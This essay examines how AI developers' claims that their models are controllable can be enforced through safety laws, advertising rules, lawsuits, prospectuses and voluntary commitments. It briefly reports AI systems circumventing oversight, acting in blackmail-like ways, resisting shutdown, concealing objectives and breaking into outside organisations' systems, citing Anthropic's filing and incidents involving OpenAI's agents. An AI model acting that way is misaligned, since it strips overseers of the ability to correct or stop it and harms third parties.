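OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. That might be a good defense for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating, "critical". It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. OpenAI either left its loss-of-control assessment out of the system cards or didn't make one, and the law seems to forbid both unless OpenAI can show that its other tests were equivalent.

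If the attorney general treated each release as one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. It could have complied by publishing a tier with a paragraph of reasoning, from which customers would have learned little about whether anyone could stop the model. Still, an outsider found this apparent breach by comparing two public documents, which was possible only because OpenAI had promised something specific.

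### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its definitions and its ban on false statements.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
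| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| False statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exemption | Same | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
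| Who can sue or fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't extend it by putting off the conclusion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. Those rules could matter more than the penalties, because they might specify what a framework has to contain. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

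The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. The Code lists loss of control among four risks that a signatory must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories agree to set risk tiers, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

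A company could therefore break the EU's rules by failing to assess the risk properly, even if it never claimed that its model was controllable. It could also boast about control in the press without breaking these particular rules, though EU consumer law forbids misleading advertising. The fines can be substantial, since three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter alone would be about $500 million.

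OpenAI's four categories of risk are the same as the EU's. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework covers much the same list, including "AI sabotage and loss of control". When a company writes one framework for both the EU and California, California's attorney general can enforce commitments that the state's legislature did not require. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that the way California implements its law will in turn affect AI governance elsewhere.

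### When "controllable" counts as advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising by almost any business. It has to show that a stated or implied claim was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Since the 1970s the FTC has also required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This rule fits control claims best. A supplier that advertises a stop button as late at most once in 1,000 attempts needs evidence for that figure when the advertisement appears, and 200 successful attempts would not be enough. A supplier without that evidence has broken the rule even if the button later turns out to work.

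The rule doesn't apply to puffery, the vague or exaggerated praise that nobody takes as fact. In 2000 a federal appeals court decided that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza," was puffery on its own but became a misleading factual claim alongside advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost the case because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

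Control claims can change in the same way. The cases so far have concerned other words, so the right-hand column here is a prediction:

| Statement | How a court might treat it |
|---|---|
| "A subordinate, controllable AI", about a future system | Probably an aim or puffery, since nobody can buy the system yet |
| "Controllable", on the page that sells an agent | Arguable, and more likely a factual claim if the page also describes a stop button |
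| "A new way to track and stop AI workloads" | A factual claim that the product can do both |
| "Staff can stop the agent within ten seconds" | A factual claim that needs timed tests |
| "Independent tests prove that staff can stop the agent" | A factual claim that needs those very tests |

A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has an incentive to make vague claims, though customers need specific ones. The rule on implied claims limits this incentive a little. If most buyers of an office agent would take "controllable" to mean that they can stop it, the FTC can hold the seller to that meaning even if the seller intended a different one.

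The FTC has applied the evidence rule to AI products. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay $193,000. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, an independent test on general writing found it was 53% accurate. Evolv made strong claims about its AI scanners' ability to find weapons when it sold them to schools, and one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. Evolv had to let some of the schools cancel their contracts.

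None of these companies had claimed that people could control a model, but the same reasoning easily extends to such claims. Advertising a shutdown procedure without testing it is no better than advertising a robot lawyer without testing it. The penalties are weak, however. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with large fines only for breaking that order, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting money back for consumers. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

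### The Florida and California suits

State laws against deceptive business practices can be harsher. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from internal and outside experts. Florida wants Altman to be held personally liable, which would concern executives more than a fine on the company. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

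Two of the statements that Florida attacks, both quoted in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, fall on opposite sides of the puffery line. OpenAI says on its website that safety is "core to our mission". A court might well call that puffery, because it describes what the company cares about. OpenAI also told parents in a LinkedIn advertisement that ChatGPT had built-in "always-on teen safety protections". An investigator can test that claim by opening a teenager's account and checking whether the protections are there and whether they ever switch off.

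Florida's case is mainly about harmful answers, so it has little bearing on whether anyone could direct or interrupt the system. California's case is much more relevant. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state filed it in the Superior Court in San Francisco. One of the two laws the state cites bans unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The state has to show that people were likely to be deceived, but not that any particular person relied on the statement. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. At the maximum penalty, more than 400 violations would exceed the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

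The other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, so a company that had never made a control claim could face the same charge. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

These older laws avoid the gaps in SB 53 because they don't require California to prove a risk of 50 deaths and have no special exemption for good faith. California will still have to show exactly what OpenAI said before July, that the assurance covered these tests, and that a reasonable person would have taken it as fact. OpenAI can argue that people used those statements to judge its products, not its unreleased research models, though its customers presumably care whether it can keep its agents inside its network.

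The suit may also bring out evidence that nobody has been able to get by asking. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that the state opened a formal investigation in August and demanded records from OpenAI at the end of September. METR's agreement with OpenAI kept METR from examining who at the company knew what in May and June, but a subpoena doesn't require OpenAI's agreement. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of state attorneys general also pressing the company for answers.

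### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to file a prospectus. If the prospectus contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share in the offering and it is worth $70 when they sue. They can claim the $30 loss, or only $10 if the company proves that a general slump in technology shares caused the other $20. Even at $10 a share, damages across hundreds of millions of shares could reach billions of dollars, far more than any penalty under SB 53.

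Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the length of that part as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Several of the warnings bear directly on control:

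- Anthropic's models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and may do so much work that human reviewers can't keep up.
- Models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
- Because models now do much of the company's coding and research, misaligned ones could end up "operating outside of our intended controls".
- Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline as they learn to conceal their objectives.
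- Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test the corresponding safety measures.

Warnings like these reduce liability because investors can't easily claim that a company hid a risk it described. Courts also tend to excuse a wrong forecast if specific warnings came with it. Congress passed a stronger version of this protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the courts' version.

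Risk warnings must also be honest about the past. Facebook once told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic's lawyers appear to have taken this into account. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The filing also discloses the four models that got into other organisations' systems, and adds that Anthropic found no evidence that they had tried to evade oversight. This last statement covers only what the company found, so it could stay true even if somebody else later finds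 such evidence.

Critics disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both descriptions fit, because Anthropic says more about losing control than any comparable company has, but lists that risk among dozens of others that could hurt the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document covers AI's harm to shareholders and leaves out the harm to everyone else. That focus follows from securities law, which protects investors. If Claude deletes a hospital's records, investors may be able to sue over the fall in the share price, but the hospital can't use the prospectus rules unless it owned shares.

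### Setting the warnings against the marketing

A customer can still use the prospectus as evidence. Take an invented example in which Anthropic advertises an agent with the slogan "you are always in control", and the agent keeps working after someone tells it to stop. The company would struggle to convince the FTC that it had a reasonable basis for "always" when it had just told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and that people or models had got around them. Pointing out that the warning was public wouldn't help, because a disclosure has to reach the people who saw the advertisement, and few customers read a share prospectus.

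Anthropic warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. A company that talks openly about a risk gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the risk. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to keep quiet, but not a decisive one, because staying silent about a known risk can also make them liable to investors.

The company told the press that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That statement is easier to reconcile with the filing, and much easier to defend, than a flat statement that Claude does not undermine oversight would have been.

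Outside a share offering, investors can sue over any public statement that reaches the market, including a blog post. They have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their loss. A Microsoft shareholder who sued over "subordinate, controllable AI" would probably fail. Courts treat most statements of corporate ambition as too vague to matter to investors, and Suleyman had admitted in the same essay that nobody knew how to achieve this one.

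The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, can act on its own. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had told investors that its AI for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders. The great majority of orders needed human help. The SEC could treat a false control claim the same way, although such a claim would overstate human involvement and Presto had understated it. The SEC did not fine Presto, but in 2024 two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI paid a total of $400,000.

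### What a customer can put in a contract

A business customer can enforce a contract directly, whereas it depends on somebody else to enforce these other laws. If the contract promises that the agent will stop within ten seconds and the agent takes a minute, the supplier has broken the contract, even if it was neither careless nor dishonest.

Getting the promise into the contract is difficult. Standard software terms often provide the product "as is", override anything the sales staff said earlier, and limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the past year. If the insurance broker pays $24,000 a year and a late stop costs it $500,000, it may recover only $24,000. It may recover nothing if "controllable" appeared only in the brochure, though such terms usually don't protect a supplier that lied.

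A broker with some bargaining power should ask to include the filled-in sentence about the mail agent in the contract, with its version, time limit and failure rate. It could also ask for the right to test the button, notice before the model changes, and a higher limit on damages if the button fails. A small broker will probably hear that the terms are not negotiable, but larger customers may do better. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections.

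Governments are the largest customers, and they can hold suppliers liable for false statements in ways that private buyers can't. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss. A developer could be liable if, to win a contract, it certified that officials could halt its agents at any time when it knew they couldn't or had deliberately avoided finding out. An employee who reveals the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%.

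Officials can choose whether to ask for such a certificate. In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and keep people overseeing it. The Pentagon, by contrast, used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on Claude. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of an agreement between a developer and the federal government.

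Public officials can also extract promises when a company needs their approval. In October 2025 OpenAI was changing its corporate structure, and California's attorney general had to decide whether to object. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". A promise to an official who can go to court is stronger than one on a website, although "prioritized" is as vague as "controllable".

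### Government access before release

The US government now sees some frontier models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

Events that month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concludes that this is licensing in practice.

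In principle this is the strongest tool available in the United States, because losing weeks of sales costs a developer far more than $1 million. It also comes before the harm, unlike a lawsuit. But a customer can't use it to judge a control claim without knowing what officials test for, what result would make them block a model, and whether they checked that anyone could stop it. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was withholding details of the framework. A developer could truthfully tell customers that the government had examined its model before release, and they couldn't tell whether the examination covered control.

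## Do voluntary promises change what companies do?

Most of what AI companies say about control is not written into any law or contract. A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually risks only criticism, and people disagree about whether that is enough to change its behaviour.

Supporters of voluntary promises say they give others a standard to enforce. Employees can cite a promise when a manager wants to skip a test, customers can ask about it before they sign, journalists can report a breach, and legislators can copy it into a bill. Critics say that promises help companies gain trust and delay regulation while requiring little of them. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* of wording their statements to please both worried and enthusiastic audiences. In June 2026 Anthropic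 wrote that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. News outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a pause, which it had not done.

### What a breach has to cost

Economists would treat a promise as a signal. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that a signal tells people something only if it is more expensive for those who lack the quality it advertises. Suppose two suppliers promise that customers can always stop their agents, and only one of them can deliver. The promise would bring either supplier *G* in extra sales. If outsiders have a probability *d* of detecting a breach, and a detected breach costs *C* in fines, lost business and departing staff, the supplier that can't deliver expects to make *G* − *dC* from promising anyway. It has a reason to stay silent only if

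*d* × *C* > *G*

With $100 million in extra sales at stake, the chance of detection has to be:

| Cost of a detected breach | Chance of detection needed to deter a false promise |
|---|---|
| $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $200 million | More than 50% |
| $1 billion | More than 10% |
| $10 billion | More than 1% |

The first row shows the maximum California can fine a developer for one violation of SB 53. Even if the state were certain to catch a false promise, the supplier would still gain $99 million from making it, after paying the fine.

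The honest supplier also has to spend *k* on engineering to keep the promise, so it will make the promise only if *k* is less than *G*. Customers can therefore tell the two suppliers apart only when *k* < *G* < *dC*. Suppose the engineering costs $40 million, *G* is $100 million, the chance of detection (*d*) is 20% and the penalty (*C*) is $1 billion. Then *dC* is $200 million, and only the honest supplier makes the promise. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, *dC* is only $50 million, so both suppliers make the promise and customers learn nothing from it.

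A vague promise gives a company little reason to change its behavior, because nobody can prove the company broke it. A promise about models used only inside the company is only slightly better, since the company holds nearly all the evidence. Publicly traded companies risk larger penalties for breaking a promise, because investors can sue over false statements.

The formula also treats a company as a single calculating person, but many people who work at AI companies care about safety and would keep a promise at a loss. It allows only for keeping or breaking a promise, but a company can also withdraw one before it is tested.

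### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included having outsiders attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on capabilities and limits. They were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

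Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered each question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors.

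The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This matters for control because a developer can't switch off a stolen copy. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for all the risks named in the commitments, including a model's ability to control other systems autonomously.

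These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this scored zero, even though keeping security measures secret can be sensible. Other scores were generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because of a partnership with a charity, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. We also can't tell from the study what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but these reports also advertise the models, so companies might have published them anyway.

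In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Many published frameworks. But in July 2026, over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had none, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

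The institute's index is the most recent independent rating of these companies. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Some of their grades appear here beside the White House scores:

| Company | White House commitments | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
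| Google (DeepMind in 2026) | 77% | C | C | D |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not rated | | |
| Amazon | 67% | Not rated | | |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | F |

The last column is the closest to controllability. It covers a company's safety research, its strategy for keeping very advanced AI safe, and how it monitors and controls the models it uses internally. No company scored higher than D+ in this column.

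The grades depend on the judgment of the reviewers, who could weight the evidence as they chose. The institute also campaigns on AI, and two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. This makes the exact ranking less reliable, but it could hardly explain the gap between a C+ and an F.

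The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under its if-then rules, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place if, for example, a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

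Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought Anthropic's promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct them.

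On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which no longer says the company will pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptable. The new version gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

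In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company said that some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible without government help, and that governments had been slow to act.

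Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and if it decided one had, it could face very expensive safeguards or a pause. The policy therefore gave the company a reason to conclude that its models were still below the threshold.

A pause would be expensive. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $180 million a day, so even if a 60-day pause cost it only 5% of its revenue for that period, it would lose about $550 million. In the formula, *k* had grown with the company, and a promise that was cheap in 2023 might no longer have been worth keeping.

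The new policy commits Anthropic to keeping its existing safeguards and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also sets public goals, which the company says "are not hard commitments". Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

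This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment, which had no exception for cases where competitors were careless, although the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds.

Critics took the change as proof that such promises are worthless. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. According to Semafor, an executive defended the decision by saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

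The trouble with this defence is that every developer can use it, and it gets stronger each time one does. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which loosening commitments speeds up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to say so than to keep a promise and use the exception. They also valued the new risk reports because these cover some models used only internally. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by the end of May, so anyone relying on it has to check which one is in force.

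The old promise had some effect before Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the filters and the other frameworks exist, and the timing is consistent with its account.

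That same week Anthropic kept a different promise and lost the Pentagon's business, because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It may have kept this promise because the limits were specific and already in force, so customers and staff would have noticed immediately if the company had given in. The promise to pause concerned a future danger that Anthropic itself would have had to declare.

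Companies can also hold back without having promised to. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies had already weakened their pledges. With a firm promise, outsiders would have known beforehand what would lead to a pause and what would end it.

### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a public statement attacking the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

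*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Safety campaigners who want AI development to stop also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. A few signatories run AI companies. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

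The first charge accurately describes what Anthropic does. The company warns about self-improving AI and builds systems that speed up AI research, and its defence is that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. The word "quietly" is fairer to the footnote, but it is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced in a long public post with its reasons and a new copy of the policy.

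The statement singles out Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed it. These positions are compatible, because a company can be the best of a poor group and still be unsafe. According to the statement, Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead. By that argument, weakening a promise should do the most damage to the company that benefits most from it.

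Anthropic's share sale the next day raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This suggests that dropping the promise did the company little financial harm. But we can't tell what the shares would have sold for otherwise, and some investors may have paid more because a pause had become less likely.

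### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

AI companies have been making these promises for only about three years, and no one can observe what the companies would have done without them. The chemical industry offers a better test. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in the late 1980s the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members had to adopt principles and codes on pollution, accidents and openness. Nobody from outside checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring them.

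King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using records from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared them with what a plant of that size in that line of business would normally emit. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers already, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

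Two mechanisms could explain this. Polluters with well-known names had the most to gain from the label, so they joined. Because the label did not distinguish clean companies from dirty ones, a member could also benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying to clean up.

In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in another, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. Members seem to have kept the part of the promise that was in their own interest, since an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

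If AI companies behave similarly, we should expect them to work hard to stop their agents from deleting company code or leaking company secrets, and less hard to prevent harm to outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took over a German wiki, and outsiders suffered much of the harm in both cases.

King and Lenox could do their study only because Congress passed a law in 1986 that required plants to report their toxic emissions every year and made the figures public. AI has no equivalent. California collects incident reports from developers but keeps them confidential, so researchers can't yet compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't.

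Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a reactor belongs to it. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, spend weeks at a plant and give it a grade, which the institute reads out at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

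Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why the companies put up with this. Another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their reactors, so each company had good reason to worry about the worst-run among them. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its two most senior executives soon left.

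American reactors averaged about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. The nuclear institute can't be credited with the whole drop, since the government also tightened its rules and there were no non-members for comparison. But unlike Responsible Care, the institute sent inspectors, and an executive could lose money or a job over a bad result.

As with nuclear utilities, a disaster at one AI company would probably bring strict regulation for all of them. But an AI company that skips a safety step may beat its competitors to market, while a utility doesn't usually gain customers by running its reactor less carefully. The nuclear institute also keeps its grades secret, so copying it might make AI systems safer but wouldn't let a customer check a particular company's claim.

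### Why did the companies ask for regulation?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Four days later Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he wanted embedded evaluators, common limits among developers in democratic countries and, if possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman supported him.

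In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to write their own rules, just before a US election and their own share offerings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from AI systems that already help to kill people in war. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

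Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the warnings would protect the largest companies from competition. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), he describes the companies building a moat and "using the safety as the reason". His argument is mostly that smaller companies will struggle to raise funds if investors and chip suppliers come to see the largest ones as the safest bet, which could happen without any new law. His argument is a weaker objection to rules like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers.

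A better way to judge a company's motives is to look at the laws it asks for. In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas on slowing down were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, it shows what it is asking for.

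Other evidence points the opposite way. Massachusetts senators have proposed requiring large AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, in The Information, reports that Anthropic disagreed with the other large companies over this proposal, apparently because it was more willing to accept the requirement. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have had no reason to break with its competitors over a requirement for actual oversight.

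Companies probably have mixed motives for making these promises, as the utilities did after Three Mile Island. A customer who can test a stop button has little reason to care why the supplier installed it. Motives matter more when nobody can check the promise, because they are then the best clue to how long the company will keep it. If a company makes a promise mainly to win sales or calm its staff, we should expect it to reconsider when the promise becomes expensive to keep.

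### From promise to law

The best evidence for the supporters' view is that several voluntary practices have become compulsory. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and say that these documents served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Legislators can more easily require something that the largest companies already do, since those companies can hardly say it is impossible. A framework required by SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of leaving out its promised risk tiers.

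A law built this way also tends to require little more than the companies had already accepted. Under SB 53, for example, each developer writes the framework it has to follow. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law required the company to keep such a promise.

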